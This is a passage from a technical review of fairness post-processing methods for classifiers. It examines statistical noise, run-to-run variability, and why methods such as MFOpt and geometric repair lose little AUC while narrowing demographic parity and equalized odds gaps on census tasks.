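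In the five-split example, the average loss of 0.0002 is 6.3 times its usual standard error but only 3.0 times the corrected one. With five splits, a two-sided t-test at the 5% level requires a ratio of at least 2.8, so the loss is barely significant using the corrected error.

Nadeau and Bengio designed the correction for the t-test, so it does not directly give new values for the signed-rank test, but it does suggest which of MFOpt's losses are reliable. With 20 trials, the average loss would have to be about 1.8 times the standard deviation of the differences to be significant under the corrected t-test. If the differences were normally distributed, MFOpt would win only about 4% of trials at that average loss, or fewer than one in 20. It won at least two on mobility, so its loss of 0.0001 there would probably not be significant, and the significance of its loss on health insurance is doubtful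 too. The losses on income, poverty and public coverage are more likely to appear again in a new sample.

The correction can widen published intervals substantially. Benger and Ligett repeated their experiment over 100 splits, with 20% of the records for testing. Their adjustment, designed for predictive parity, lowered average accuracy from 0.8190 to 0.8167. They calculated 95% intervals of roughly ±0.0004 by resampling the 100 results, which treats the splits as independent. The correction would make these intervals about five times as wide, enough that they would overlap. The overlap wouldn't show that the loss is noise, because the intervals also don't account for the pairing of results within each split.

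The ACS is large enough to avoid this problem. A researcher could divide the data for the national income task into 20 separate samples of 83,000 people and run one trial on each. The trials would then share no people, so the usual standard error would be much more accurate.

### How noise inflates the worst-bin gap

Sampling noise can raise or lower a measured AUC, but it usually makes a worst-bin gap larger, because that gap comes from the bin where chance and any real difference combine to give the largest value.

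Suppose two groups have identical score distributions, with 2% of each group in each of 50 bins. The test set contains 10,000 people from one group and 1,000 from the other. The standard error of the difference in one bin is

√(0.02 × 0.98 × (1/10,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0046

The largest of 50 such differences averages about 2.5 standard errors from zero, so the measured gap would be about 0.012 even though the true gap is zero. If a quarter of each group is positive, the measured gap among positives alone would be about 0.023.

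These figures aren't much smaller than some of the gaps Hsu and colleagues started with, such as 0.017 for demographic parity on income. Without the group sizes, readers can't tell how much of those gaps was noise. Researchers can estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce by repeatedly shuffling the group labels in the test set, recalculating the base model's gap each time, and averaging the results.

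If noise adds a similar amount to the gap before and after the adjustment, the measured percentage reduction will be too small. This may be one reason the gap on mobility fell by only a fifth when the target was half.

Expected assignment can have the opposite effect, because dividing people among neighboring bins averages out some of the noise. Suppose an adjustment keeps half of every bin in place and moves a quarter to each neighboring bin, in both groups. This treats the groups identically, yet it reduces the noise in each bin by about 39%. In the example above, the measured gap would fall from 0.012 to about 0.007 without any real improvement. MFOpt moves people as little as possible, so the effect is probably smaller, but Hsu and colleagues did not test for it. Measuring the gap after random draws would remove most of this advantage.

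### How much fairness results vary between runs

In 2018, Friedler and colleagues ran a range of fairness methods on ten random splits of five datasets and found "surprising variability" in the fairness measures across splits. Some datasets were very small. One had 118 people, which leaves about 39 for testing when a third are held out.

*FairPrep* (2019) offers another explanation, which is that earlier researchers hadn't tuned their base models. Its experiment on credit risk covered 1,344 runs with 16 random seeds and included two post-processing methods. In many cases, tuning raised accuracy and made the fairness results vary less. This supports Hsu and colleagues' decision to tune a new forest in every trial, although tuning can't remove the sampling noise in a small test group.

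In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 models on resamples of the training set, tested them all on the same people, and repeated this for ten train-test splits. For each person, they calculated the chance that two of the models would agree. With random forests on the COMPAS data, this chance was below 70% for about half the people and close to 50% for nearly a quarter, whose predictions were essentially arbitrary. The average differences in error rates between groups were still fairly small.

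They also tried letting the models vote and making no prediction when too few agreed. Error rates were then close to equal across groups on almost all their tasks, including three ACS tasks in California. They concluded that many reported disparities reflect the choice of a few individual models, and that fairness methods are often unnecessary on these benchmarks.

That conclusion is too strong for some census comparisons. Part of the improvement came from leaving out the people who were hardest to classify, which an agency often can't do. Jiang and Dobriban's equalized odds gap of 0.14 between men and women was already an average over 50 seeds, so it doesn't come from the choice of a single model. The finding matters more for small gaps, where one model could show a disparity that most others trained on the same data would not.

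Randomness in training can change fairness results even when the data stay the same. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reports large differences in fairness between training runs of the same neural network, and attributes much of this variation to the order of the data during training. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six speech recognition models differed only in their random seed. For Black speakers, the spread between the models was 2.7 times as wide as the interval obtained by resampling the test data for one model. An interval from a single training run can therefore be much too narrow.

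The adjustment itself may add very little randomness. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes rerunning a post-processing method for an early warning system with 20 seeds. The results for gender and residency were identical every time. For age, only the smallest group's results changed, and its false positive rate varied by no more than 0.005. These reruns don't measure how the results would change with different people in the training and test sets. Measuring that requires a new split, a newly trained base model and a newly fitted adjustment in every trial.

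## The AUC losses reported on census tasks

On six ACS tasks, MFOpt lowered AUC by 0.0001 to 0.0008 and narrowed the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps by about a third on average. Some other methods lost more than 0.01 AUC on similar data, though several of them narrowed the gaps much further.

### MFOpt on six tasks

The table gives averages from the 20 trials that Hsu and colleagues ran on census data from California, Oregon and Washington, sorted from the largest AUC loss to the smallest. Each of the two gaps is the largest in any of 50 bins, so it can look much smaller than a difference in selection rates.

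| Task | AUC | Change | Demographic parity gap | Change | Equalized odds gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public coverage | 0.7932 → 0.7924 | −0.10% | 0.0300 → 0.0204 | −32% | 0.0403 → 0.0236 | −41% |
| Income | 0.8907 → 0.8902 | −0.06% | 0.0172 → 0.0126 | −27% | 0.0362 → 0.0231 | −36% |
| Poverty | 0.8319 → 0.8316 | −0.04% | 0.0246 → 0.0154 | −37% | 0.0396 → 0.0226 | −43% |
| Travel time | 0.7439 → 0.7437 | −0.03% | 0.0313 → 0.0208 | −34% | 0.0404 → 0.0268 | −34% |
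| Mobility | 0.7413 → 0.7412 | −0.01% | 0.0183 → 0.0149 | −19% | 0.0469 → 0.0327 | −30% |
| Health insurance | 0.7183 → 0.7182 | −0.01% | 0.0603 → 0.0322 | −47% | 0.0676 → 0.0579 | −14% |

An AUC loss of 0.0008 means eight fewer correctly ordered pairs in every 10,000. On mobility and health insurance, the losses are so small that rounding matters. Two averages that differ by 0.0001 after rounding to four decimals could have differed by almost zero or by as much as 0.0002 before rounding.

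Hsu and colleagues conclude that some fairness is available "practically for free". That is a reasonable description of these reductions, but the aim was to halve each gap, and none of the 12 fell by half on the test records. The demographic parity gap on health insurance came closest, at 0.0322 against a target of about 0.030.

Poverty had the best overall result, with large reductions in both gaps for an AUC loss of 0.0003. Mobility had the smallest reduction in the demographic parity gap, so its AUC loss was low partly because little changed. Health insurance had the largest reduction in the demographic parity gap and the smallest in the equalized odds gap. The small equalized odds reduction may be because few people buy insurance directly from an insurer. The gap among positives would then be estimated from a small sample, and an adjustment fitted to the training records might work poorly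 on new ones. This is a guess, because Hsu and colleagues do not report whether positives or negatives produced the worst gap.

Similar reductions in the fairness gaps can come with different AUC losses. The demographic parity gap fell by 0.0092 on poverty and 0.0096 on public coverage, and the equalized odds gap fell by 0.0170 and 0.0167, respectively. Yet the AUC loss was more than twice as large on public coverage.

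Part of the difference may come from the solver. The two tasks with the largest AUC losses, income and public coverage, are also the two where the solver stopped furthest from a provably optimal solution in the separate solver comparison. The other four tasks rank in nearly the same order on both measures. But the tasks with larger losses also tend to have better base models, which have more correctly ordered pairs to lose. Six tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

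MFOpt also narrowed the predictive parity gap on all six tasks, by 9% on public coverage and up to 45% on health insurance.

### Comparisons with two other methods

Hsu and colleagues compared MFOpt with one post-processing method and one in-processing method. In each trial they ran the competing method first and measured its gaps. They then set each MFOpt tolerance to half the base model's gap or half the competing method's, whichever was smaller. MFOpt therefore often had a stricter target than in the six-task experiment.

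| Task and method | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poverty, 14 East Coast states** | | | |
| Base model (random forest) | 0.8319 | 0.0212 | 0.0329 |
| Pleiss and colleagues | 0.8149 | 0.0137 | 0.0230 |
| MFOpt | 0.8310 | 0.0106 | 0.0142 |
| **Mobility, five western states** | | | |
| Base model (random forest) | 0.7471 | 0.0117 | 0.0266 |
| Rezaei and colleagues | 0.6619 | 0.0124 | 0.0291 |
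| MFOpt | 0.7470 | 0.0088 | 0.0167 |

The post-processing method from *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) lost 0.0170 of AUC on poverty, about 19 times as much as MFOpt, and narrowed both gaps less. It picks a random share of the group with the better error rates and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. This keeps the scores calibrated but discards the model's information about those people. If the method replaces 20% of a group's scores, 36% of the positive-negative pairs within that group include at least one replaced score.

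The comparison favors MFOpt in one respect, because Pleiss and colleagues designed their method to equalize a weighted combination of error rates while preserving calibration, whereas MFOpt directly limits the gaps in the table. Even so, an AUC loss of 0.0170 matters to anyone who needs to rank people. The predictive parity gap, measured bin by bin, also rose from 0.15 to 0.41 under the Pleiss method, but only to 0.155 under MFOpt.

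In the poverty experiment, MFOpt reduced the demographic parity gap by 50% and the equalized odds gap by 57%, and lowered AUC by 0.0009. In the three western states, it reduced the same gaps by 37% and 43% and lowered AUC by 0.0003. The AUC loss was about three times as large with the larger reductions, but part of the difference may come from the two experiments using different states.

The comparison on mobility is much less informative about fairness methods. The in-processing method, from *Fairness for Robust Log Loss Classification* (Rezaei, Fathony and colleagues, 2020), trains a form of logistic regression. Hsu and colleagues compared it with a random forest, which can learn thresholds and combinations of features that a logistic regression misses unless someone adds them by hand. The 0.085 difference in AUC is probably mostly due to the model types, and Hsu and colleagues name the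 limits of logistic regression as the method's weakness. To measure how much the fairness condition lowers AUC, they would have had to report the AUC of an ordinary logistic regression on the same splits.

The mobility figures have two other problems. Hsu and colleagues write that the method of Rezaei and colleagues had a smaller equalized odds gap than the forest, but their figures show a slightly larger one, 0.0291 against the forest's 0.0266. They also report identical results for the training and test records, including the standard deviations. Forests normally score better on the records they were trained on, so at least one set of results was probably copied by mistake.

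### Effects of the bin count and the solver

In their bin-count test on the national income task, Hsu and colleagues also measured the gaps, always over 100 bins. Four of the eight results show the pattern:

| Bins used by MFOpt | AUC after adjustment | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.8712 | 0.0174 | 0.0224 | 15% |
| 40 | 0.8740 | 0.0179 | 0.0195 | 1% |
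| 50 | 0.8743 | 0.0215 | 0.0239 | 1% |
| 60 | 0.8743 | 0.0179 | 0.0237 | 2% |

Going from 25 to 50 bins raised the AUC by 0.0031, almost four times the largest loss in the six-task experiment. A badly chosen bin count can therefore lower the AUC more than the fairness adjustment does. Hsu and colleagues suggest that MFOpt had too few ways to meet the same tolerances with 25 bins.

The main results all used 50 bins, a setting that tied for the highest AUC in this test but left the largest demographic parity and equalized odds gaps of all eight. Hsu and colleagues preferred 40 bins overall, which had smaller gaps and an AUC only 0.0003 lower. They also caution that they did not intend MFOpt to be fitted with one number of bins and evaluated with another. The test used only one split, so the differences between neighboring settings may not hold on new data.

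A failed solution can lower the AUC far more. When Hsu and colleagues compared the two solvers on the training records, the average AUCs differed by at most 0.0003 on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, public coverage, the exact solver reached 0.8149, while the step-by-step solver, which often failed to converge, reached only 0.5420, barely better than random scores. MFOpt users should therefore check the AUC and the solver's status before attributing a large loss to the fairness conditions.

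Choosing a different trade-off can also lower the AUC. On the health insurance task, Hsu and colleagues started from an adjusted solution with an AUC of 0.7434. Cutting its predictive parity gap from 0.0123 to 0.0067, without widening the other two gaps, lowered the AUC to 0.7422. That loss of 0.0012 is larger than any in the six-task experiment. They found no solution that narrowed only the demographic parity gap or only the equalized odds gap in exchange for a lower AUC, but they searched only a coarse grid of tolerances.

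### Geometric repair and full matching

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues measured larger losses with geometric repair, which moves both groups' scores toward a common distribution. They tested it on two versions of income prediction and averaged the results over ten trials. One version used a logistic regression on the folktables income task, with racial groups. The other used a support vector machine, which separates positives from negatives with a curved boundary, on the old Adult data, with men and women as the groups.

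They included two other methods. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) moves scores all the way to a common distribution, which geometric repair does only at its strongest setting. *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2015) is a pre-processing method that changes the model's inputs instead of its scores.

| Data and method | AUC | Average TPR gap | TPR gap at the worst threshold |
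|---|---|---|---|
| **ACS income, racial groups** | | | |
| No adjustment | 0.834 | 0.219 | 0.430 |
| Geometric repair | 0.816 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Full matching of scores | 0.800 | 0.028 | 0.129 |
| Changed inputs | 0.810 | 0.042 | 0.106 |
| **Adult, men and women** | | | |
| No adjustment | 0.884 | 0.065 | 0.114 |
| Geometric repair | 0.882 | 0.014 | 0.042 |
| Full matching of scores | 0.878 | 0.052 | 0.104 |
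| Changed inputs | 0.769 | 0.014 | 0.080 |

On ACS income, geometric repair removed 89% of the average TPR gap and lowered AUC by 0.018, which means 18 fewer correctly ranked positive-negative pairs in every 1,000. On Adult, it removed 78% of a much smaller gap and lowered AUC by only 0.002. The two experiments used different data, groups and models, so we can't tell which of these differences made the AUC loss smaller on Adult.

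Full matching lost more AUC than geometric repair on both datasets and left a larger TPR gap, because it can overshoot when base rates differ. On ACS income, geometric repair stopped about three quarters of the way to the common distribution. If full matching is taken as the whole distance, the last quarter accounts for nearly half of the AUC loss (0.016 of 0.034) and doesn't reduce the TPR gap.

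When Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues aimed for equalized odds instead, the AUC after geometric repair was the same to three decimals on both datasets. On ACS income, their average equalized odds measure fell from 0.142 to 0.021. On Adult, where repair lowered AUC by 0.002, the average fell only from 0.035 to 0.032, and the value at the worst threshold rose from 0.077 to 0.079.

The results on this measure are harder to interpret than the TPR results. On ACS income the measure starts at 0.142, which is less than the average TPR gap alone (0.219), so it can't be the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues describe it as the false negative rate (1 − TPR) plus the FPR. If they added the two rates within each group before comparing groups, differences could cancel. In the first section's invented example, the rates add up to 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 for group A and 0.36 + 0.053 = 0.413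 for group B, a difference of only 0.013, while the equalized odds gap is 0.16.

The largest loss in the table, 0.115, comes from changing the inputs on Adult. An argument in *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026) may help explain it. The paper proves that a prediction computed from a set of inputs can't depend on group membership more strongly than the inputs do. Making the inputs independent of group therefore guarantees demographic parity, but it is often more than necessary because it also removes differences that the model would never have used. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same method lost only 0.024 on ACS income.

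### FROC and FairPOT

Vummintala and colleagues tested FROC, which lowers the higher group's ROC curve, on the Adult dataset, with men and women as the groups. They plot the AUC loss at each tolerance but don't tabulate it. For each model plotted, the loss shrinks to zero as the tolerance loosens, as expected once the original curves already meet the limit.

Their text gives figures for accuracy. For a logistic regression, the largest difference between the men's and women's curves was 0.08. Reducing it to 0.05 lowered accuracy by less than 0.1%, and the largest accuracy loss in any of their experiments was about 2%. These losses are for the threshold with the best accuracy, so they don't measure the loss in AUC, which covers all thresholds.

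We can still put a rough upper limit on the loss in women's AUC for the logistic regression. If the difference of 0.08 is vertical, FROC has to lower the women's curve by at most about 0.03, so the area under it can't fall by much more than 0.03. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because the curves are more than 0.05 apart over only part of their length. This limit doesn't apply to the AUC for everyone.

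The paper that introduced FairPOT, which moves only the top scores of one group, reports no results on Adult or ACS data. Liu and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, a bank's marketing records, COMPAS and clinical records used to predict autism, with 20 repetitions each. They plotted AUC against the xAUC disparity, so their results also don't show how much AUC is lost by narrowing demographic parity or equalized odds gaps.

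One of their findings does agree with the census results. On the autism records, full matching narrowed the disparity more than FairPOT but substantially reduced AUC. On the artificial, bank and COMPAS data, FairPOT had a higher AUC than the three competing methods at every level of disparity, though with settings chosen on the test data.

### Comparing losses between studies

On the ACS income task, geometric repair lost 36 times as much AUC as MFOpt (0.018 against 0.0005). These losses don't show that it is the worse method, because the two were tested under different conditions. Geometric repair removed most of a large gap between racial groups, while MFOpt removed roughly a third of a gap between groups that Hsu and colleagues don't name. The base models also differed. To compare the methods, a researcher would have to apply both to the same scores and measure the AUC at several matching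 levels of the same gap.

Matching the gap requires calculating it the same way each time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* that researchers calculate demographic parity and TPR gaps sometimes from predicted probabilities and sometimes from yes-or-no decisions. If everyone in group A scores 0.52 and everyone in group B scores 0.48, the average scores differ by 0.04, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.50 selects all of group A and none of group B, a gap of 1. Swapping the two groups' scores would leave the size of both gaps unchanged but could greatly change the AUC.

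The same check applies to the AUC, because an AUC calculated from decisions isn't comparable with one calculated from scores. The results above for MFOpt and geometric repair avoid this problem because both methods return new scores or bins.

None of these experiments measured the AUC lost to post-processing on the employment task. Hsu and colleagues left it out, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested only income prediction, and Vummintala and colleagues used Adult, whose label is also income. Geometric repair would be a practical way to measure this loss because it uses percentiles instead of bins, so it can still adjust scores when some bins would contain members of only one group.

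## Why a small AUC change can accompany a large fall in disparity

MFOpt narrowed its gaps by about a third on average and lowered AUC by less than 0.001, while geometric repair removed most of a much larger gap and lowered AUC by 0.018. An adjustment can lower AUC only by reordering pairs of one positive and one negative. If the two people have nearly the same chance of a positive label, the base model ranks them correctly only slightly more than half the time, so reversing their order lowers AUC very little.

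### Pairs within a group and pairs across groups

With two groups, there are four kinds of pair, because the positive and the negative can each come from either group. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, write the overall AUC as a weighted average over these kinds:

AUC = Σ over groups g and h of (g's share of all positives) × (h's share of all negatives) × P(g's positive outscores h's negative)

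Raising every score in group B by the same amount preserves the order within each group, so the two within-group AUC terms don't change. The cross-group terms change in opposite directions, because group B's positives outscore group A's negatives more often and group A's positives outscore group B's negatives less often.

The cross-group terms can differ widely even when the within-group terms are similar. Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, with not reoffending as the positive label. Its AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants. But Black defendants who did not reoffend outscored white violent reoffenders in only 60% of pairs, compared with 81% when the races were swapped.

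The weights also limit how far the AUC can move. If base rates are equal and group B makes up a share s of the population, cross-group pairs make up 2s(1 − s) of all pairs. That is 50% for two equal groups, 18% if group B is a tenth of the population and 4% if it is a fiftieth. In the last case, an order-preserving adjustment could change the overall AUC by no more than 0.04, however badly it ranked group B against everyone else.

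### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have base rates of 0.45 and 0.35. The model summarizes each person's features as a log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how many times more common those features are among positives than among negatives. In both groups, this ratio is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, and its mean is 1.125 for positives and −1.125 for negatives.

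The correct score combines this evidence with the group's base rate:

Score = log-likelihood ratio + ln(base rate / (1 − base rate))

The second term is −0.201 for group A and −0.619 for group B. The offset between the groups is therefore 0.418, which is how much lower a member of group B scores than a member of group A with equally strong evidence. Scores are in log-odds, where 0 means a 50% chance of a positive label, and converting them to probabilities wouldn't change anyone's rank.

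For normal scores, Kallus and Zhou give the chance that a positive outscores a negative as the difference between their means, divided by the square root of the sum of their variances, and passed through the standard normal distribution function Φ. Here the divisor is √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.121:

- Within either group: Φ(2.25 / 2.121) = 0.8556
- A's positive against B's negative: Φ((2.25 + 0.418) / 2.121) = 0.8958
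- B's positive against A's negative: Φ((2.25 − 0.418) / 2.121) = 0.8061

Group A has 0.45/0.80 = 56.25% of the positives and 0.55/1.20 = 45.83% of the negatives, which gives the weights in the table. The last two columns show the results when an agency raises group B's scores to halve or remove the offset.

| Positive and negative | Share of pairs | Correct with full offset | Correct with half | Correct with none |
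|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from A | 25.78% | 0.8556 | 0.8556 | 0.8556 |
| Both from B | 23.70% | 0.8556 | 0.8556 | 0.8556 |
| From A and from B | 30.47% | 0.8958 | 0.8768 | 0.8556 |
| From B and from A | 20.05% | 0.8061 | 0.8320 | 0.8556 |
| **All pairs (AUC)** | 100% | **0.8579** | **0.8573** | **0.8556** |

Removing the offset worsens the third row by 0.040 and improves the fourth by 0.050. In every 10,000 pairs, 122 that were ranked correctly become incorrect and 99 that were ranked incorrectly become correct, for a net loss of only 23. The third row's loss is larger than the fourth row's gain because the third row has more pairs, since group A has more of the positives and group B has more of the negatives.

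The gaps change much more than the AUC. At a threshold of 50%, the TPR is Φ((1.125 − 0.201) / 1.5) = 0.731 in group A and Φ((1.125 − 0.619) / 1.5) = 0.632 in group B. The difference of 0.099 is also the equalized odds gap, because the FPRs differ by less.

| Amount added to B's scores | AUC | AUC loss | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8579 | 0 | 0.099 | 0.132 |
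| 0.21 | 0.8573 | 0.0006 | 0.048 | 0.094 |
| 0.42 | 0.8556 | 0.0023 | 0 | 0.054 |
| 0.69 | 0.8515 | 0.0064 | 0.057 | 0 |

Halving the offset roughly halves the equalized odds gap and lowers AUC by 0.0006. Removing the rest of the offset lowers AUC by another 0.0017, about three times as much.

### Why the loss grows with the square of the shift

The first part of the adjustment is cheap because the starting scores already give the best possible ranking. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, show that ranking people by their true chance of a positive label, η, maximizes AUC. They also derive how much any other ranking loses. In terms of AUC, with p as the overall base rate, their result is:

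AUC loss = average over random pairs of [ | η − η′ | if the new order is wrong, otherwise 0 ] / (2p(1 − p))

Here η and η′ are the two people's true chances of being positive, and an order is wrong if it puts the person with the lower chance first. Suppose η = 0.52 and η′ = 0.50. The probability that the first person is positive and the second negative is 0.52 × 0.50 = 0.26, and the probability of the reverse is 0.50 × 0.48 = 0.24. Swapping them therefore lowers the expected number of correctly ordered positive-negative pairs by only 0.02. Swapping people with chances of 0.90 and 0.10 would lower it by 0.80.

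A small shift changes the order only of people whose scores were already close. Doubling the shift reorders about twice as many pairs and doubles the average difference in η within them, so the AUC loss is about four times as large. In the example, halving the offset reorders about 110 of every 10,000 positive-negative pairs, with a net loss of 6 correctly ordered pairs. Removing the offset entirely reorders about 220, with a net loss of 23. All the AUC losses in the table are close to 0.0133 times the square of the shift.

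The gap, by contrast, shrinks from the start. Each small increase in group B's scores moves some of its members over the threshold, so the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to the increase.

Researchers have proved similar rules for predicting numerical amounts. *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS* (2023) measures disparity as the difference between groups' average predictions, and performance by squared error. An adjustment that keeps a share α of that difference adds (1 − α)² of the extra error that removing the whole difference would add. Halving the difference therefore adds a quarter of that error, the same fraction as in the AUC example.

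*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) describes the best partial adjustment in this setting as a weighted average of the unconstrained prediction and the fully fair one. In the simulated data of *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (2020), full demographic parity has an extra error of 2.0 in theory, but keeping a fifth of the original unfairness reduces it to 0.61. That unfairness measure grows with the square of the distance between the groups, so keeping a fifth of it means keeping about 45% of the distance. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) applies the same rule to counterfactual fairness, which asks whether a person's prediction would have been different had they belonged to another group.

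These theorems cover squared error, and AUC follows the rule only approximately, but the census results of Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues fit it well. On ACS income, fully matching the groups' scores lowered AUC by 0.034. Geometric repair aimed at the TPR gap moved scores about 0.73 of the way to a full match, so the rule predicts a loss of 0.73² × 0.034 ≈ 0.018, the same as the measured loss. This is a single comparison, and the full-matching figure comes from a separate method.

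### Why demographic parity costs more

Once the offset is gone, positives have the same score distribution in group A as in the other group, and the same is true of negatives, so equalized odds holds at every threshold. But a larger share of group A is positive, so the classifier selects a larger share of its members. The remaining demographic parity gap is the difference in base rates times TPR − FPR, or 0.10 × (0.731 − 0.188) = 0.054.

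To close this gap at the 50% threshold, the agency has to raise group B's scores by 0.69, which reduces the AUC to 0.8515. Group B's TPR is now 0.057 higher than group A's, so the adjustment has created a new equalized odds gap. Matching the two score distributions percentile by percentile would close the demographic parity gap at every threshold and give an AUC of about 0.852.

The shift of 0.69 is 1.65 times the shift for equalized odds, so its square is about 2.7 times as large, which accounts for the larger loss. The loss of 0.006 is still small because base rates in this example differ by only 10 percentage points. Larger differences would require larger shifts.

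### A lower bound on errors that often has no effect

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that demographic parity sets a minimum on the two groups' combined errors:

Error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ | base rate in A − base rate in B | − demographic parity gap

If 45% of a group are positives and the classifier selects 40%, it must be wrong about at least 5% of the group. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same selection rate, so its distances from their two base rates add up to at least the difference between those base rates. The two groups' error rates must therefore also add up to at least that difference.

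In the worked example, the bound is 0.10 when the demographic parity gap is zero. The unadjusted scores already have error rates of 0.225 in group A and 0.208 in group B, a total of 0.433, so the bound doesn't require any additional errors. The shift that achieves demographic parity raises the total to 0.456, but the bound doesn't determine the size of this increase.

The best models in Cruz and Hardt's ACS experiments were between 71.3% and 83.1% accurate. If both groups had the average error rate, their two error rates would add up to between 0.34 and 0.57. The bound would require more errors only if the groups' base rates differed by more than that sum.

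Zhao and Gordon tested neural networks on the Adult data, where the base rates are 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women. The ordinary network's error rates for men and women already added up to 0.275, more than the 0.197 difference in base rates. They then trained networks to hide gender in their internal features, using penalties of different strengths. One setting cut the demographic parity gap from 0.189 to 0.032 and raised the combined error to only 0.295. The strongest setting narrowed the gap slightly further, to 0.028, but raised the combined error to 0.360. The lower bound on combined error at that gap is only 0.169, so it doesn't explain the last increase. Overly aggressive training is a more likely cause.

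The bound matters most for very accurate classifiers. With base rates of 0.45 and 0.35, a perfect classifier would have to misclassify at least 5% of people to satisfy demographic parity, but its AUC could fall by much less. Suppose it ranks all positives above all negatives in each group, and the agency then matches the groups' percentiles. Group A's positives start at its 55th percentile and group B's at its 65th, so the only pairs that can be misordered are those between group A's positives and group B's negatives in this range. They make up about 1% of all positive-negative pairs, and half of them end up in the wrong order, which lowers the AUC by about 0.005.

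A similar calculation for any two groups of equal size with a perfect classifier gives an AUC loss of δ² / (8p(1 − p)), where δ is the difference in base rates and p is their average. Doubling δ quadruples the AUC loss but only doubles the minimum error, so a tiny AUC loss can accompany a substantial loss of accuracy.

### When one group's scores carry less information

The worked example assumes that the model separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups. If group B's log-likelihood ratios instead have means of 0.72 and −0.72 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and base rates stay the same, the AUC is 0.802 within group B and still 0.856 within group A.

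| Scores | AUC within A | AUC within B | Overall AUC | Equalized odds gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.856 | 0.802 | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Offset removed | 0.856 | 0.802 | 0.831 | 0.064 |
| Equalized odds at every threshold | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0 |

Removing the offset cuts the gap at the 50% threshold by two thirds and lowers AUC by only 0.003. But shifting scores can't achieve equalized odds at every threshold, because the groups have different ROC curves. To do that, the agency has to make group A's scores as uninformative as group B's, because post-processing can't raise a curve, as Vummintala and colleagues note.

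One way to match group A's scores to group B's is to add random noise with a standard deviation of 1.125 to group A's log-likelihood ratios, then multiply them by 0.64. Positives in group A then have a mean of 1.125 × 0.64 = 0.72 and a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.125²) × 0.64 = 1.2, the same as in group B. This step lowers AUC by another 0.029, ten times as much as removing the offset.

The noise reorders people within group A as well as across groups, so the within-group pairs no longer limit the AUC loss. The square rule also stops applying, because group A's within-group AUC loss is the area between its old and new ROC curves, and lowering the curve half as far removes only about half of that loss. A small tolerance can still reduce the loss a lot if it makes the noise unnecessary.

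With these scores, post-processing can reach an AUC of at most 0.802 under exact equalized odds, but a new model might use more information about group B. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) argues that building the condition into training, with all the available features, never performs worse than adjusting a finished model and generally performs better. That claim applies to the best possible predictors, and Cruz and Hardt found no such advantage in accuracy when they compared actual methods on ACS tasks.

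### When narrowing the gap raises AUC

Hsu and colleagues write that they "obviously do not expect better AUC" from MFOpt than from the unconstrained model. They are right if the base model already ranks people as well as possible, but a trained model can get the offset between groups' scores wrong.

Suppose the model in the original example, with equally informative scores, exaggerates the difference in base rates and gives group B an offset of 0.837 instead of 0.418. Its AUC is 0.8557, and its equalized odds gap is 0.208. Halving the offset corrects it, raising the AUC to 0.8579 and cutting the gap to 0.099. Removing the offset closes the gap and gives an AUC of 0.8556, only 0.0001 below the starting point.

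More generally, if the offset is too large by e and the agency reduces it by t, the AUC loss is approximately proportional to t² − 2te. The AUC rises until t equals e, then falls back to its original value when t reaches 2e. If the model had instead made the offset too small, even a small reduction would lower the AUC, by an amount roughly proportional to t.

Kallus and Zhou transformed one group's scores with an increasing function chosen to equalize the two cross-group terms. On the Adult data, with Black and white people as the groups, these terms averaged 0.865 and 0.944 over repeated splits before the adjustment. After it, they were 0.895 and 0.898, and the overall AUC fell from 0.905 to 0.902. The overall AUC also fell from 0.743 to 0.730 on COMPAS and from 0.798 to 0.779 on German credit records, but rose from 0.771 to 0.772 on heart disease data from the Framingham study. Kallus and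 Zhou don't report a statistical test of these changes, so the small increase could be due to chance.

An incorrect offset might also explain part of MFOpt's small losses. Hsu and colleagues note that random forests, which they used in every experiment, tend to be poorly calibrated, meaning their scores don't match the actual share of positives. If a forest exaggerated the difference between groups, narrowing it would recover some AUC. This would fit the few trials on mobility and health insurance in which MFOpt had the higher AUC, but random variation could also explain them.

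An agency can check for this by comparing each group's average score with its actual share of positives on held-out records. If the model underestimates group B, the agency should correct that error before making any fairness adjustment. The correction has to differ between groups, since recalibrating everyone with the same increasing function wouldn't change the ranking.

### Partial targets and worst-bin gaps

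The AUC losses in the MFOpt experiments also look small because Hsu and colleagues aimed to halve each gap rather than close it. Under the square rule, removing a third of a gap reduces AUC by only a ninth as much as closing it. On the income task, MFOpt cut the equalized odds gap by 36% and lost 0.0005 of AUC. If the rule held, closing the gap would reduce AUC by about 0.0005 / 0.36² = 0.004.

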